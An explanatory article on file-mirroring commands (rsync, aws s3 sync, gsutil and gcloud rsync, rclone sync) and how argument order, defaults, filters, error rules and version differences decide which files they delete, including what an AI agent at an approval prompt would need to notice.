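# Mirroring commands that delete: wrong direction, empty sources and AI agents

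## What a mirroring command does

A mirroring command makes the files in one place, the destination, match those in another, the source. It copies files that are missing or out of date at the destination and deletes files there that the source lacks. People use such commands to keep backups, publish websites and move data in and out of cloud storage. Four well-known tools do this: rsync, a long-established program for copying files within or between computers; `aws s3 sync`, for Amazon's storage service S3; `gsutil rsync`, for Google Cloud Storage; and `rclone sync`, from a program that works with many storage providers.

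People give these commands in a terminal, a window that takes typed instructions in place of clicks. Each instruction is a line of text. It opens with the name of a program, and after the name come arguments (the things the program should work on) and options (letters or words with a hyphen or two in front, which change how the program behaves). Here is a complete one:

`rsync -a --delete photos/ backup/`

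The program is rsync. The option `-a` makes it include subfolders and keep details such as file dates, `--delete` turns deletion on, and the last two words name the folders. When the user presses Enter, rsync starts without stopping to list the files it will remove. The deleted files do not go to the desktop's recycle bin.

### Source and destination

In that line, `photos/` is the source, the location the command reads from, and `backup/` is the destination, the location the command changes to match the source. `photos/` is the source only because it comes first. If the user swaps the two names, the line is still valid, but rsync will make the photo folder match the backup.

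Either side can be remote. The rsync manual calls sending local files to another machine a push and fetching files from it a pull. One side is always local, because rsync does not copy between two remote hosts. The cloud tools can copy between two remote locations. They work with buckets (named containers in cloud object storage) and prefixes (the leading parts of objects' names, which people use like folders). An old copy of gsutil's help text, kept in the code of the Chromium browser project, has an example that ends in `gs://mybucket1 gs://mybucket2`. The command changes only the second bucket, whose name differs from the first by one digit.

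Source and destination are roles in a command, and they don't show which files matter to the user. The authoritative side is the side whose contents the user wants to keep. In a correct mirroring command, the authoritative side is the source, but none of the tools lets the user state separately which side is authoritative. A program given two locations makes the second match the first, whether the first holds ten years of photographs or almost nothing.

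### The delete set

Ordinary copying adds files to the destination and replaces outdated ones. Mirroring is copying that also deletes from the destination whatever the source lacks. The difference is easiest to state with sets. Let S be the set of files in the source before the run, and D the set in the destination. After a copy, the destination holds every file that was on either side:

D after copying = S ∪ D

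After a full mirror, it holds the source's files and no others:

D after mirroring = S

The files that disappear are the delete set, those in D that are not in S, or D − S for short. ("Full" means that the command covers everything in both locations. Filters and errors can shrink the delete set, and the tools differ in how they treat them.)

Suppose the source holds three files and the destination five:

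S = {budget, letter, notes}
D = {budget, letter, minutes, photos, thesis}

A mirror from S to D copies `notes`, which only the source has. It keeps `budget` and `letter`, which both have, but replaces the destination's version with the source's if they differ. It deletes `minutes`, `photos` and `thesis`, which only the destination has (D − S). The destination ends up with three files, whereas a plain copy would have left it with six.

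The size of the delete set is the number of files in D minus the number that the two sides share, here 5 − 2 = 3. If the source has a thousand files but none of their names match, the command still deletes all five files in the destination. A user can also lose data that is not in the delete set, since overwriting `budget` destroys its previous contents.

Mirroring, like subtraction, depends on the order of its arguments. With the same two folders swapped, the delete set is S − D, which contains only `notes`, and the five files survive. Which order is right depends on what the folders are. The first order usefully clears out the five-file folder if that folder is an old backup full of discarded drafts. But it deletes the user's thesis if the three-file folder is on a new laptop where she has restored only some of her files.

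A guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to version 1 of its command-line tool shows how a sync can delete files in either direction. The example begins with the same three files in a local folder and under a bucket prefix. The user deletes `MyFile1.txt` from the folder and syncs the folder to the bucket without the deletion option, and the bucket keeps its copy. When the user repeats the command with `--delete`, the tool deletes that copy. The user then deletes `MyFile3.txt` from the bucket and syncs from the bucket to the folder with `--delete`, and the tool deletes the local copy.

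In this example the user had removed each file on purpose, so she wanted the deletions. The program could not detect that, because it compares two listings as they stand when it runs, and a file that someone deleted last week looks the same as one that never arrived.

### Syntax and defaults

All four tools take the source first and the destination second, but they differ in whether they delete anything by default.

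| Command | Order of arguments | Option that turns deletion on | Deletes by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rsync` | source, then destination | `--delete` | No |
| `aws s3 sync` | source, then destination | `--delete` | No |
| `gsutil rsync` | source, then destination | `-d` | No |
| `rclone sync` | source, then destination | none needed | Yes |

Unlike the other tools, rclone deletes files on `sync` without a deletion flag. Its manual directs anyone who does not want deletions to `rclone copy`, and `sync` carries a warning about data loss. So "sync" means an additive copy in Amazon's tool and a mirror in rclone's. In a thread on rclone's forum, *Question regarding sync from local folder to google cloud bucket*, a user syncing a Windows folder to a Google bucket asked whether the command deletes files without any deletion flag, since that "seems the opposite of rsync". The user had looked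 at the manual but wanted to make sure, and the reply confirmed it. Someone used to the AWS command who runs `rclone sync` without checking will get deletions even though no flag in the command indicates them.

Google is replacing gsutil, which it now describes as a "legacy" tool that is "minimally maintained", and recommends the newer `gcloud storage` commands. As of October 2026, gsutil still works and comes with Google Cloud's main command-line package. According to Google Cloud's *Install gsutil*, it will leave that package after March 2027, but people will still be able to install it separately, which Google suggests for those who want to keep existing scripts running. Old scripts that call gsutil will be around for years.

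`gcloud storage rsync`, the successor to `gsutil rsync`, takes its arguments in the same order and also leaves extra files in place by default, according to Google Cloud's reference page *gcloud storage rsync*, last updated in July 2026. The command deletes them only if the user adds `--delete-unmatched-destination-objects`. Unlike `-d` and `--delete`, that flag names the side that will lose files. Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether both sides can be local. The reference page includes an example that mirrors one local folder to another, but Google Cloud's *Transition from gsutil to gcloud storage* requires at least one side to be in the cloud.

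Single-letter options are a hazard for anyone who switches between these tools, because the same letter can have different meanings. In gsutil, `-d` means delete, but in rsync it transfers directories without recursing into them. The difference in `-n` is worse. In rsync, gsutil and rclone, it gives a dry run, which prints the planned copies and deletions without making them. In `gcloud storage rsync`, it means "no clobber", so the command makes real changes but doesn't overwrite existing files. Google does not describe this option as preventing deletions. Someone who converts an old gsutil script, translates the deletion flag correctly and leaves `-n` unchanged could therefore delete files while expecting a dry run.

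### Why people want deletion

One reason people turn deletion on despite the risk is to handle renamed files. If a user renames `draft` to `final` and copies the folder to a backup again, the backup holds both files, because an ordinary copy doesn't remove the old one. After a year of this, the backup contains many outdated files, and whoever restores from it has to work out which ones were current. A mirror deletes `draft` from the backup as it adds `final`.

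Deleted files pile up in the same way in backups. *Backup utility does not remove non existing items while syncing*, a bug report from GitLab, whose software hosts code and runs automated builds, describes this problem in a scheduled backup job. The job copied the contents of remote buckets to a working disk, added a dump of the database, packed everything into one archive and uploaded the archive to a backup bucket. On Google's cloud, it copied the remote buckets using `gsutil rsync` without `-d`.

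To reproduce the fault, the reporter ran builds whose output files expired after an hour, made a backup, waited a couple of hours and made another. By then the expired files should have been gone from the bucket, but they were still on the working disk, so the job packed them into the new archive. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the contents of the bucket at successive backups, the disk after the nth backup held S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ, when the team wanted only Sₙ. Such an archive keeps growing as new files are added to the bucket, and restoring from it would presumably bring back files that GitLab had deliberately deleted.

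The remedy was to turn deletion on with `-d`, a change a developer proposed in GitLab's *Make sure that gsutil rsync command is removing local files*, which lists the original report as closed. The flag is the right choice here because the bucket is the authoritative side, it comes first in the command, and the working disk should hold nothing that the bucket does not. If any of those conditions is missing, the case for the flag no longer holds. The bug report quotes gsutil's caution that the option "can delete data quickly" if the user gives the wrong combination of source and destination.

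A blanket rule against deletion would have left GitLab's backups wrong, and it would make a true mirror impossible. The user instead needs to know, for each run, which side holds the data worth keeping.

### When an agent types the command

Mirroring commands are increasingly written by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the agent's commands and determines which ones need a person's approval. For those, it displays an approval prompt that shows the command and waits for a yes or no.

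Suppose the user has asked the agent to "get the data folder and the bucket back in sync", and the prompt shows this:

`aws s3 sync s3://team-data ./data --delete`

If colleagues have been updating the bucket and the local folder is a stale copy, the command is harmless and probably what the user meant. If the local folder holds a week of results that nobody has uploaded, the command deletes them. The command's text is identical in both cases, so the agent and the person at the prompt have to tell them apart from the request, the contents of the two locations, or what they know about how the files got there. Does an agent recognize that the harm depends on which location holds the data?

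## How the four tools decide what to delete

Mirroring commands follow the rule that the destination loses whatever the source lacks, but they apply it to lists of files. A file can be absent from the source's list while it is still in the source. A filter may hide it, or the program may lack permission to read it. In one bug in Amazon's tool, the program failed to match files because one list was in an unexpected order. The four tools handle these cases differently, so a person or agent who knows one tool well can still be wrong about what another will delete.

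### One run, step by step

All four tools follow the same few steps. They list the files in the source and the destination, then pair files that have the same path below the folders given in the command. If the command gives `photos/` and `backup/`, then `photos/2024/beach.jpg` pairs with `backup/2024/beach.jpg`. The tools compare the two files in each pair, copy whatever is new or changed, and delete the destination files that have no match in the source.

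The matching step is easiest to see in Amazon's tool, because its source code is public. Amazon's *comparator.py* (2013) goes through the source's and destination's lists of file names together, both in the same alphabetical order, and looks at the next name on each. If the names are the same, the program compares the two files and moves on in both lists. If the source's name comes first alphabetically, the destination can't have that file, because the name would already have appeared in its list. The program copies the file and moves on in the source's list only. If the destination's name comes first, the source can't have that file. With `--delete` on, the program marks it for deletion and moves on in the destination's list only. When one list runs out, the files left in the other have no match.

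The table follows this procedure for the earlier example of a three-file source and a five-file destination.

| Next in source | Next in destination | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| `budget` | `budget` | Compares the two versions |
| `letter` | `letter` | Compares the two versions |
| `notes` | `minutes` | Deletes `minutes` |
| `notes` | `photos` | Copies `notes` |
| (end of list) | `photos` | Deletes `photos` |
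| (end of list) | `thesis` | Deletes `thesis` |

The program only needs to compare one name from each list at a time, which matters when a bucket holds millions of objects. rsync and rclone also work from sorted lists. rsync always sorts the names into an internal transfer list, according to its manual. rclone sorts each directory's listing, and does so on disk to save memory once a listing passes a million entries.

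The tools differ more in how they compare the files in a pair. By default, rsync replaces the destination's copy if its size or last-modified time differs from the source's, even if the destination's copy is newer. rclone compares size and modification time, or a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents). According to Google Cloud's reference page, `gcloud storage rsync` compares modification times and uses checksums only when times are unavailable.

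`aws s3 sync` uploads a file if the sizes differ or the local version is newer. AWS's reference page, *sync*, is inconsistent about downloads. In one example, the tool downloads an object that is newer than the local file. But according to the entry for `--exact-timestamps`, the default is to skip same-sized files "unless the local version is newer than the S3 version". If the second account is right, a user who edits a downloaded file without changing its size will lose the edit at the next download, even with `--delete` off.

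None of these comparisons affects which files a mirror deletes, because that depends only on their names. A mirror deletes a destination file if no source file has the same name, even if the destination file is newer than anything in the source or is the only good copy of someone's work. It also treats a renamed file as new, unless the user turns on rclone's `--track-renames`, which looks for renamed files and moves the existing copy where possible.

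### When one list is out of order

Amazon's method treats a name as missing from the other list if it hasn't turned up by now. This works only if both lists are in the same order. S3 normally returns names in byte order, which ranks characters by their numeric codes. Amazon's *filegenerator.py* (2013), the code that lists the files, is written to put local files in the same order.

Amazon's code adds a slash to each folder's name before sorting. In byte order, `test.txt` comes before `test/1.txt`, because a full stop has a lower code than a slash. Without the added slash, the folder `test` would sort before `test.txt`, and its contents would be listed too early. Windows paths use backslashes, which fall elsewhere in the order, so the code sorts them as if they were forward slashes.

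Suppose the source and destination hold the same five files but list them in different orders. The source's list reads `a, b, c, d, e`, and the destination's reads `b, c, d, e, a`. The program compares `a` with `b`, treats `a` as missing from the destination and schedules it for copying. The next four names match. The source's list has now run out while the destination's still has `a` on it, so the program treats `a` as missing from the source and schedules it for deletion too, even though neither side has changed.

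A user of Amazon's tool, jeffgardnerdev, reported this problem in issue 8470 on the tool's public bug tracker, *AWS S3 sync operations do not work with S3 directory buckets*. The user synced five objects from a standard bucket to a directory bucket, a type of bucket used for the S3 Express One Zone storage class. The first sync worked. A second, run immediately afterwards, copied one of the five objects again because, according to the debug messages, the file did not exist at the destination. With `--delete`, the tool deleted that object from the destination and then copied it back. The object came first in the standard bucket's listing and last in the directory bucket's, as `a` does in the example.

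jeffgardnerdev suspected the listing order, and the evidence supports that diagnosis. Amazon's matching code would produce this behavior from those two lists. An AWS employee reproduced the fault, and AWS's later technical explanation pointed to a part of its documentation headed "Sorting order of returned objects".

Based on the code, the program should reach the copy of the misplaced object at the start of the lists and its deletion at the end, but jeffgardnerdev saw the deletion come first. This is probably because the tool runs many transfers at once, so a quick deletion can finish before a slower copy that started earlier. If so, the order depends partly on chance. With a long listing, the deletion could finish last, and the destination would then lack a file that the source has.

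AWS responded by disabling `sync` for directory buckets in versions 1.32.25 and 2.15.13 of the tool, and strongly recommended upgrading to them. AWS's *Differences for directory buckets* lists the command as unsupported and suggests `s3 cp --recursive`, which copies files without deleting any. Sorting the directory bucket's list before comparing would presumably have worked too, but the program would then have to read the whole list before doing anything else. According to a comment in Amazon's listing code, avoiding this was one reason for the code's design.

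### When deletion happens

If the connection drops or someone notices a mistake and stops the run, what is left depends on the order in which the tool copies and deletes. The order makes no difference if the run finishes.

rsync has four options for the timing. With plain `--delete`, it uses `--delete-during` if the rsync on the other end is version 3.0.0 or newer, and `--delete-before` if it is older.

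| Option | When rsync deletes | What is left if the run stops while copying |
|---|---|---|
| `--delete-before` | Before it copies anything | The extra files are gone and only some of the new ones have arrived |
| `--delete-during` | In each folder, just before it updates that folder | The extra files are gone from the folders it reached and remain in the rest |
| `--delete-delay` | After copying, from a list it made along the way | The extra files are all still there |
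| `--delete-after` | After copying, from a separate comparison at the end | The extra files are all still there |

Suppose a user renames `draft` to `final` and then updates a backup. With `--delete-before`, rsync first deletes `draft` from the backup, so if the connection drops before `final` is copied, the backup has neither file. With `--delete-after`, the same failure leaves `draft` in place. In both cases, running the command again repairs the backup if the source is still intact.

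Deleting early can still be useful because it frees space on a nearly full destination, which may be the only way to fit the new files in. However, according to the rsync manual, it delays the start of copying, which can cause the transfer to time out. `--delete-delay` works well with `--fuzzy`, which saves network traffic by building a new file from a similar old one at the destination. Early deletion could remove the old file before rsync had used it.

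rclone has `--delete-before`, `--delete-during` and `--delete-after`, and the last is its default. This gives people a little time to notice a mistake. Suppose someone starts a mirror in the wrong direction and stops it while files are still copying. With rclone's default, the command hasn't yet deleted anything, although it may have overwritten some files. With rsync's, the extra files are already gone from every folder it has reached. (The grace period is short if the wrong source is nearly empty, because there is then little to copy.)

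Amazon's tool has no option to control when deletions happen. Its matching code passes on copies and deletions in a single stream, in name order, and an older version hosted on Gemfury sends both to the same transfer manager. Deletion therefore seems to begin as soon as the tool finds a file to delete, so an interrupted run would leave some files copied and others already deleted. Google Cloud's reference page for `gcloud storage rsync` lists no option for deletion timing either.

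### When the program cannot read the source

rsync and rclone skip deletion when they can't read a source file or open a folder. Without reading the file, they can't check whether the destination's copy is out of date, and without opening the folder, they can't list its contents.

If rsync hits an input or output error on the sending side, it turns off deletion for the run. According to its manual, this is meant to keep temporary failures, such as a network drive that stops responding, from causing "a massive deletion of files on the destination". rclone has a broader rule and deletes nothing at the destination if any error occurs during the run. By its documentation's wording, that would include a failure to copy a file.

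How well such a rule works depends on when the tool deletes. rclone normally deletes at the end, after it has detected every error. Current versions of rsync delete folder by folder as they go, so by the time rsync reaches an unreadable folder, it has presumably already deleted files in earlier ones. With `--delete-before` or `--delete-after`, rsync scans the entire source first, so it should find an unreadable folder before deleting anything. Only deletion after copying can also take copying errors into account.

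Under these rules, one unreadable file can stop all deletions. In a thread on rclone's forum, *Delete after IO error*, a user who synced a PC to a server sometimes got "access denied" on a file, and rclone then reported that it would not delete anything. The user asked whether the destination would keep growing until every such error was fixed. Under rclone's rule, it would keep old copies of files deleted or renamed on the PC until a run finished without an error.

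rsync users have had the same complaint. Simon (2023), in *I/O errors other than IOERR_GENERAL should not suppress deletion*, a comment on an old rsync bug report, described mirroring one Mac backup disk to another. Three hidden system folders on the first disk were off limits to his account, so rsync printed "IO error encountered -- skipping file deletion" and left every extra file in place. He added options to exclude the three folders and got the same errors. Only running rsync with administrator rights made the deletions work, and that did not help with the automatic job he wanted to set up.

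Both rsync and rclone have an option, `--ignore-errors`, that makes them delete even when there are I/O errors. It would have solved the problem for both users, but it would also remove the protection when the unreadable folder is full of documents. Someone trying to make an exact mirror, or an agent told to make one, will discover the option quickly. It is sensible to find out what the program could not read before using the option.

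Amazon's tool, by contrast, appears to keep deleting after errors. AWS's reference page gives no rule that errors stop deletion, and the code suggests that failing to read a local file can itself lead to a deletion. When the listing code meets a local file that it can't read, it prints a warning and leaves the file out of the list. If the bucket holds a copy of that file, the matching code finds no local file to pair with it, and `--delete` removes the copy.

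Suppose `report.csv` is in a local folder and its backup is in a bucket. Someone changes the permissions on the local file, so the account running the nightly sync can no longer open it. Going by the code, the tool then skips the local file and deletes the backup. If it can't open a folder, it skips the whole folder and deletes every object under the matching prefix. This conclusion comes from reading the two pieces of code together, and Amazon may have changed them in later versions. A user could check this safely with a scratch bucket and one unreadable file.

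The warning is easy to miss. In *uploading csv files from temp location to aws s3 using run command*, a post on the user forum of the data-analysis company Alteryx, a user described an upload that worked but returned error code 2. (Programs return a code when they end, and zero means success.) The tool had warned that it was skipping an unreadable temporary file. The user wanted to know how to ignore the code, which was reasonable for a temporary file in an upload. But a script that routinely ignores code 2 would also hide the deleted backup in the example.

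Google's reference page for `gcloud storage rsync` does not state whether an unreadable source file protects its copy from deletion. The page describes a `--continue-on-error` option, which makes the command finish its remaining operations after a failure and then return an error code. The option works only if the user sets the command to run one operation at a time, and by default it runs several in parallel. Until Google documents such protection, it is safer to assume that the copy of an unreadable file can be deleted.

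### Which folders the command covers

A mirroring command deletes only within the part of the destination that it covers, and in rsync a single character can change how large that part is. If the source's name ends in a slash, rsync copies the contents of the folder. Without the slash, it copies the folder itself, by name, into the destination. These two commands from the manual therefore do the same thing:

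`rsync -av /src/foo /dest`

`rsync -av /src/foo/ /dest/foo`

The difference is mostly a nuisance until deletion is on. Suppose a user backs up two folders to an external disk, both without the slash:

`rsync -a --delete photos backup/`

`rsync -a --delete letters backup/`

The disk now holds `backup/photos` and `backup/letters`. Each command covers only its own subfolder, so the backup of the letters doesn't touch the photos. A month later, the user updates the photos but adds a slash, perhaps because the shell's auto-complete put it there:

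`rsync -a --delete photos/ backup/`

This command makes `backup/` itself match the contents of `photos`. The source has pictures at its top level and no folder named `photos` or `letters`, so rsync deletes both of those folders from the disk and copies the pictures directly into `backup/`. The pictures survive because the source still has them, but the backup of the letters is gone. By default, rsync deletes the extra items in a folder just before updating it, so for a while the disk has no complete copy of the pictures either.

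The opposite mistake is much less harmful. If the user starts with the slash and later leaves it off, rsync creates a new folder, `backup/photos`, and fills it. The command deletes only inside that folder, so the older files directly in `backup/` remain. The user wastes some disk space and has an outdated set of pictures to clear up.

Wildcards also change the scope. In `rsync -a --delete photos/* backup/`, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) replaces `photos/*` with the names of the items in the folder before rsync starts. Because rsync receives the items but not the folder itself, it doesn't delete extra files at the top level of `backup/`. If one of the items is a subfolder, rsync still deletes extra files inside the backup copy of that subfolder. A user who sees stale files at the top level could wrongly conclude that the deletion option isn't working.

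rclone has no slash rule. It always syncs the contents of the source folder, as rsync does with the slash, and this catches people who bring the other habit with them. Someone who backs up the same two folders might write:

`rclone sync photos remote:backup`

`rclone sync letters remote:backup`

The second command makes `backup` match `letters`, so it deletes all the photos that the first one uploaded. The user has to name the subfolders in the destination, `remote:backup/photos` and `remote:backup/letters`, and rclone creates them if they don't exist.

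The examples in AWS's and Google's documentation also copy the contents of the source folder. Amazon's command covers everything under the destination bucket and prefix, or the whole bucket if the user leaves off the prefix. Google's command goes into subfolders only if the user adds `--recursive`, whereas Amazon's always does.

### Filters

Filters narrow the scope by pattern. A user might exclude `*.tmp` to keep temporary files out of a backup. The program then ignores `.tmp` files in the source, but with deletion on, it also needs a rule for whether to delete any that are already in the destination.

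By default, rsync does not delete excluded files at the destination. According to the manual, an exclude rule hides matching files when rsync lists the source and protects matching files at the destination from deletion. `--delete-excluded` removes the protection but still hides the source files. If a rule excludes `.tmp` files, rsync then deletes every `.tmp` file at the destination, including copies of files that the source still has. Users can also write a rule that only hides or only protects files.

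rclone has the same default and the same `--delete-excluded` option, but its filters include more than patterns. `--max-age 7d`, for example, limits a run to files from the past week. Used alone, it saves time and leaves older files at the destination in place. With `--delete-excluded` added, by rclone's stated rule, it would delete every older file from the destination, which in most backups is nearly everything. rsync's limits on file size work differently. `--max-size` only stops rsync from transferring large files and has none of the side effects of an exclude rule, so it neither protects files at the destination nor exposes them.

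Amazon's tool doesn't delete excluded files, and its reference page lists no equivalent of `--delete-excluded`. According to AWS's user guide, a pattern meant to control deletion has to describe the files as they appear at the destination. The guide's example is confusing. It begins with the same three files in the local folder and the bucket, and then a sync with `--delete` removes `MyFile88.txt` from the bucket because the exclude pattern doesn't cover it. But the tool's rule gives no reason to delete a file that is still in the local folder, so the example makes sense only if someone had removed the local file first.

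Google's command takes regular expressions, a pattern language in which `*` has a different meaning than in the other tools. To match names that end in "abc", the user writes `.*abc$` instead of `*abc`. Google's reference page describes the option as excluding matching objects from the command and does not mention deletion separately.

With all of these, if a pattern doesn't match what the user thinks it does, the files it was supposed to protect can be deleted. Simon's exclusions, for example, had no effect. When he ran rsync with administrator rights, the output listed two of the three folders he had excluded, so rsync was still processing them. He had written out their full paths, such as `/Volumes/Backup1/.TemporaryItems`. rsync matches a pattern with a leading slash from the top of the source folder, so he probably needed just `/.TemporaryItems`. rsync didn't warn him that the patterns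 were unused, and he concluded that excluding the folders didn't solve his problem.

Some options that aren't filters also remove files from the list. By default, Amazon's tool follows symbolic links (small files that point to other files) and uploads whatever they point to. With `--no-follow-symlinks`, it leaves the links out of its list. Judging by the code, someone who uploads a folder with the default setting and later syncs it with both `--no-follow-symlinks` and `--delete` would delete the objects that were uploaded through the links.

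### The same command under a different rsync

Several programs go by the name rsync, and a command that is safe under one may delete files under another. The developer 7onic gave a first-hand account of a case on a Mac in *Build & Release #1*. 7onic keeps a software project in a private folder that holds everything and a public folder that holds only the open-source part. A script used rsync to mirror selected folders from the private folder to the public one.

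The public folder also contained a `.git` subfolder, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history and the address it sends changes to. The script had to leave this subfolder alone. It used `--delete-excluded`, which lets rsync delete excluded files, with the rule `--filter='P .git'` to protect `.git`. According to the rsync manual, explicit protect rules still work alongside `--delete-excluded`, so the combination was sound.

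The script worked for weeks. On April 8, 7onic ran it unchanged, saw normal output and then found that `.git` was gone. 7onic blames a macOS update that had replaced the original rsync with openrsync, an independently written program that takes the same commands but apparently did not apply the protect rule in the same way.

The project's history was safe on GitHub, but the repair went badly and took four hours. 7onic removed the protect rule and ran the script again, and the private project's `.git` ended up in the public folder. A test commit then went to the private project, and a careless merge deleted 321 files from the working copy before 7onic rolled everything back. Most of that damage came from Git and haste, and only the first deletion is evidence about rsync.

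The diagnosis is 7onic's own, and the post includes no side-by-side test of the two programs. 7onic also reports keeping the exclude rule for `.git` during the attempted repair, but according to rsync's documentation, that rule should have stopped rsync from copying the private `.git`. Either openrsync differs there as well, or 7onic misremembered which options were in place. Still, an unchanged script that suddenly deletes a protected folder suggests that the program it ran had changed. In 7onic's permanent fix, the script moves `.git` out of the destination before rsync starts and puts it back afterwards, so protecting it doesn't depend on a filter.

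Macs were unusual even before the switch. The error message that Simon posted in 2023 shows that macOS 13.4.1 had rsync 2.6.9, which the rsync manual groups with "really old versions". The original program's behavior also varies by version. Before version 2.6.7, `--delete` did nothing unless the user also asked rsync to go into subfolders.

An agent that learned rsync from its manual and from scripts written for Linux may therefore predict the wrong result on a Mac, even if it reads the command correctly. It can run `rsync --version` to find out which program it is using.

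## What is lost when source and destination are swapped

A mirroring command with the right options, filters and program version can still destroy work if its source and destination are swapped. If a user leaves out the destination, rsync only lists the source's files, but it runs a swapped command as usual.

### A laptop and last week's backup

Suppose a laptop holds 1,000 files and last week's backup holds 970, with 950 file names in common. Since the backup, the user has edited 40 of the shared files, created 50 new ones and deleted 20 that she no longer wanted, which now exist only in the backup. The laptop is the authoritative copy, so the right command mirrors the laptop to the backup.

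| Files | Laptop to backup (right) | Backup to laptop (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 only on the laptop | Copied to the backup | Deleted from the laptop |
| 40 edited on the laptop | New versions replace old ones in the backup | Old versions replace new ones on the laptop |
| 910 unchanged | Left alone | Left alone |
| 20 only in the backup | Deleted from the backup | Copied to the laptop |
| Number on each side afterwards | 1,000 | 970 |

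The reversed command turns the laptop into a copy of last week's backup. It destroys work in 90 files, 50 by deletion and 40 by overwriting, and restores the 20 that the user had deleted. The overwritten files may be harder to notice because they are still in the folder and still open, but the week's changes are missing.

Counting the files doesn't reveal much either. In the reversed run, S is the backup and D is the laptop. With E for the number of edited files that the command overwrites, the two quantities are:

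Files whose work is lost = |D − S| + E = 50 + 40 = 90

Change in the number of files = |S| − |D| = 970 − 1,000 = −30

The number of files on the laptop falls by only 3 percent because the 20 returning files partly offset the 50 deleted ones, and overwriting files doesn't change the count. If the user had deleted 50 files that week instead of 20, the laptop and the backup would each have held 1,000 files before the run, and the count would not have changed. The reversed run deletes 50 files, which is not an unusual number (a run in the right direction would delete 20), so a limit on deletions can easily let it through.

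Running the right command afterwards doesn't help, because the two sides are now identical and there is nothing to copy. The backup never had the new files or the edits, so the user loses everything she did since the last correct run.

Leaving deletion off prevents only part of the damage. A plain copy from the backup to the laptop keeps the 50 new files and brings back the 20 old ones, leaving 1,020 files on the laptop, but it still overwrites the 40 edits. The warning about reversed locations in the old gsutil help text from Chromium's code is about the `-d` option, so a user who leaves it off could wrongly conclude that direction no longer matters.

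### Which edits survive

Whether a reversed run destroys all 40 edits depends on how the tool decides which files need updating. Suppose 30 of the edits changed the file's size and 10 did not, perhaps because the user replaced one digit with another in a table.

By default, rsync and rclone don't check which version is newer, so the reversed command overwrites all 40. The reversed gsutil command does too. According to Google Cloud's transition guide, gsutil treats a file as unchanged only if both size and modification time match.

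rsync's `--update` option changes this result. It makes rsync skip any file whose copy at the destination is newer than the source's. The laptop's edited files are newer than last week's versions, so all 40 edits survive the reversed run. The 50 new files do not. `--update` restricts which files rsync transfers, and it has no effect on deletion.

rclone has an `--update` option with the same meaning, and Google's newer command has one called `--skip-if-dest-has-newer-mtime`. In the right direction, these options cost the user nothing in this example, because the laptop's files are the newer ones. But they can get in the way when she wants an older version back. If she ruins a chapter today and tries to restore last week's copy with `--update`, the tool skips that file, because the ruined version is newer.

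The protection also depends on the dates showing when each file was last edited. In the rclone forum thread *Can rclone judges files are the same*, a developer describes adding support for a storage service that dates each file by its upload time. A file created at 8 o'clock and uploaded at 9 looks an hour newer in the cloud, although the two copies are identical. Suppose the user edits a report on her laptop on Monday, and on Tuesday an old computer uploads its outdated copy. The cloud's copy has the later date, so a download on Wednesday with `--update` would replace Monday's edit with the older text.

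Both rsync and Amazon's tool have a `--size-only` option, which ignores dates. With this option, the reversed run overwrites the 30 edits that changed a file's size and leaves the other 10 alone, but a run in the correct direction never copies those 10 edits to the backup.

#### Amazon's rule for downloads

The default behavior of `aws s3 sync` depends on whether the user is uploading or downloading. An upload replaces a same-sized object only if the local file is newer.

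AWS's reference page contradicts itself about which copy must be newer for the modified time to trigger a download. It is the object in the page's example, but the local file in the entry for `--exact-timestamps`. AWS's guide to version 1 gives a third rule, that any difference in size or modified time triggers a download.

A user tested this in October 2024 and posted the results on AWS's question site (*aws s3 sync …*, 2024). The local file and the copy in the bucket were both 77 bytes. When the local file was eight minutes newer, the tool overwrote it with the older copy from the bucket. The user then set the local file's date back to October 2, six days before the bucket copy's date, and the tool downloaded nothing.

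Both results fit the `--exact-timestamps` entry, and the second contradicts the other two rules. The test used only one file and an old version of the tool (1.18.147), but the entry is still on AWS's reference page. The documentation for GDAL, a software library for geographic data, compares the default of GDAL's sync command to Amazon's and gives the same rule, that a download replaces a same-sized local file if the local file is newer.

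This seemingly backwards rule may be meant to stop the tool from downloading the user's own uploads. S3 dates an object by when it arrived, so a file edited at 8 and uploaded at 9 is newer in the bucket than on the user's disk. If the tool downloaded every newer object, it would fetch that file again. The developer in the rclone thread had the same problem and proposed a similar solution, treating a local file as unchanged if it is older than the cloud copy.

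The rule is especially harmful when someone syncs in the wrong direction, though, because it skips same-sized files that she hasn't touched and replaces the ones she has edited. If the laptop's backup is in a bucket, the reversed command is a download that overwrites all 40 edits.

The result is different if the bucket is the authoritative side. Suppose the bucket holds the 1,000 current files and the laptop holds last week's 970. The reversed command is then an upload. It replaces the 30 changed files whose sizes differ but skips the 10 whose sizes match, because the laptop's versions are older. In total, it destroys the work in 80 files instead of 90.

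| Reversed command, with deletion on | Edits overwritten | New files deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rsync` | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| `rsync --update` | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| `rsync --size-only` | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| `rclone sync` | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| `rclone sync --update` | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| `gsutil rsync` | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| `aws s3 sync`, downloading | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| `aws s3 sync`, uploading | 30 | 50 | 80 |

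With `--exact-timestamps`, the tool downloads a same-sized object whenever the two dates differ at all, so the edited files are still overwritten. `--no-overwrite` would save them because it transfers only files that the destination lacks. AWS describes that option as preventing overwriting and does not mention deletion, so a user who combines it with `--delete` should expect to lose the 50 new files.

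### Why the order is easy to mistake

Making a backup and restoring from one use the same two locations in opposite orders:

`rsync -a --delete laptop/ backup/`

`rsync -a --delete backup/ laptop/`

The first line makes the backup. The second restores last week's versions of everything if the laptop's files are damaged. Someone who restored a folder last month may still have the second line in the terminal's command history, where it is easy to pick by mistake.

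The words "local" and "remote" describe where the files are, not which copy is authoritative. The local side is authoritative for a person backing up a laptop, but the remote side usually is for a team that keeps its data in a shared bucket, where each member's local folder is a copy. One person may well do both in a day with the same tool. rsync's terms "push" and "pull" have the same limitation, since a pull can be a routine update or can destroy a week's work.

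The English phrase "sync A to B" is also ambiguous. Syncing a watch to the station clock changes the watch, which is named first, but a mirroring command changes whatever is named last. "Sync the bucket to the folder" can therefore mean two opposite commands, and AWS's reference page uses it for both. The page says that in its first example the user "syncs the bucket" to the local directory, and the command uploads local files to the bucket. It describes the third example in almost the same words, but that command downloads files from the bucket.

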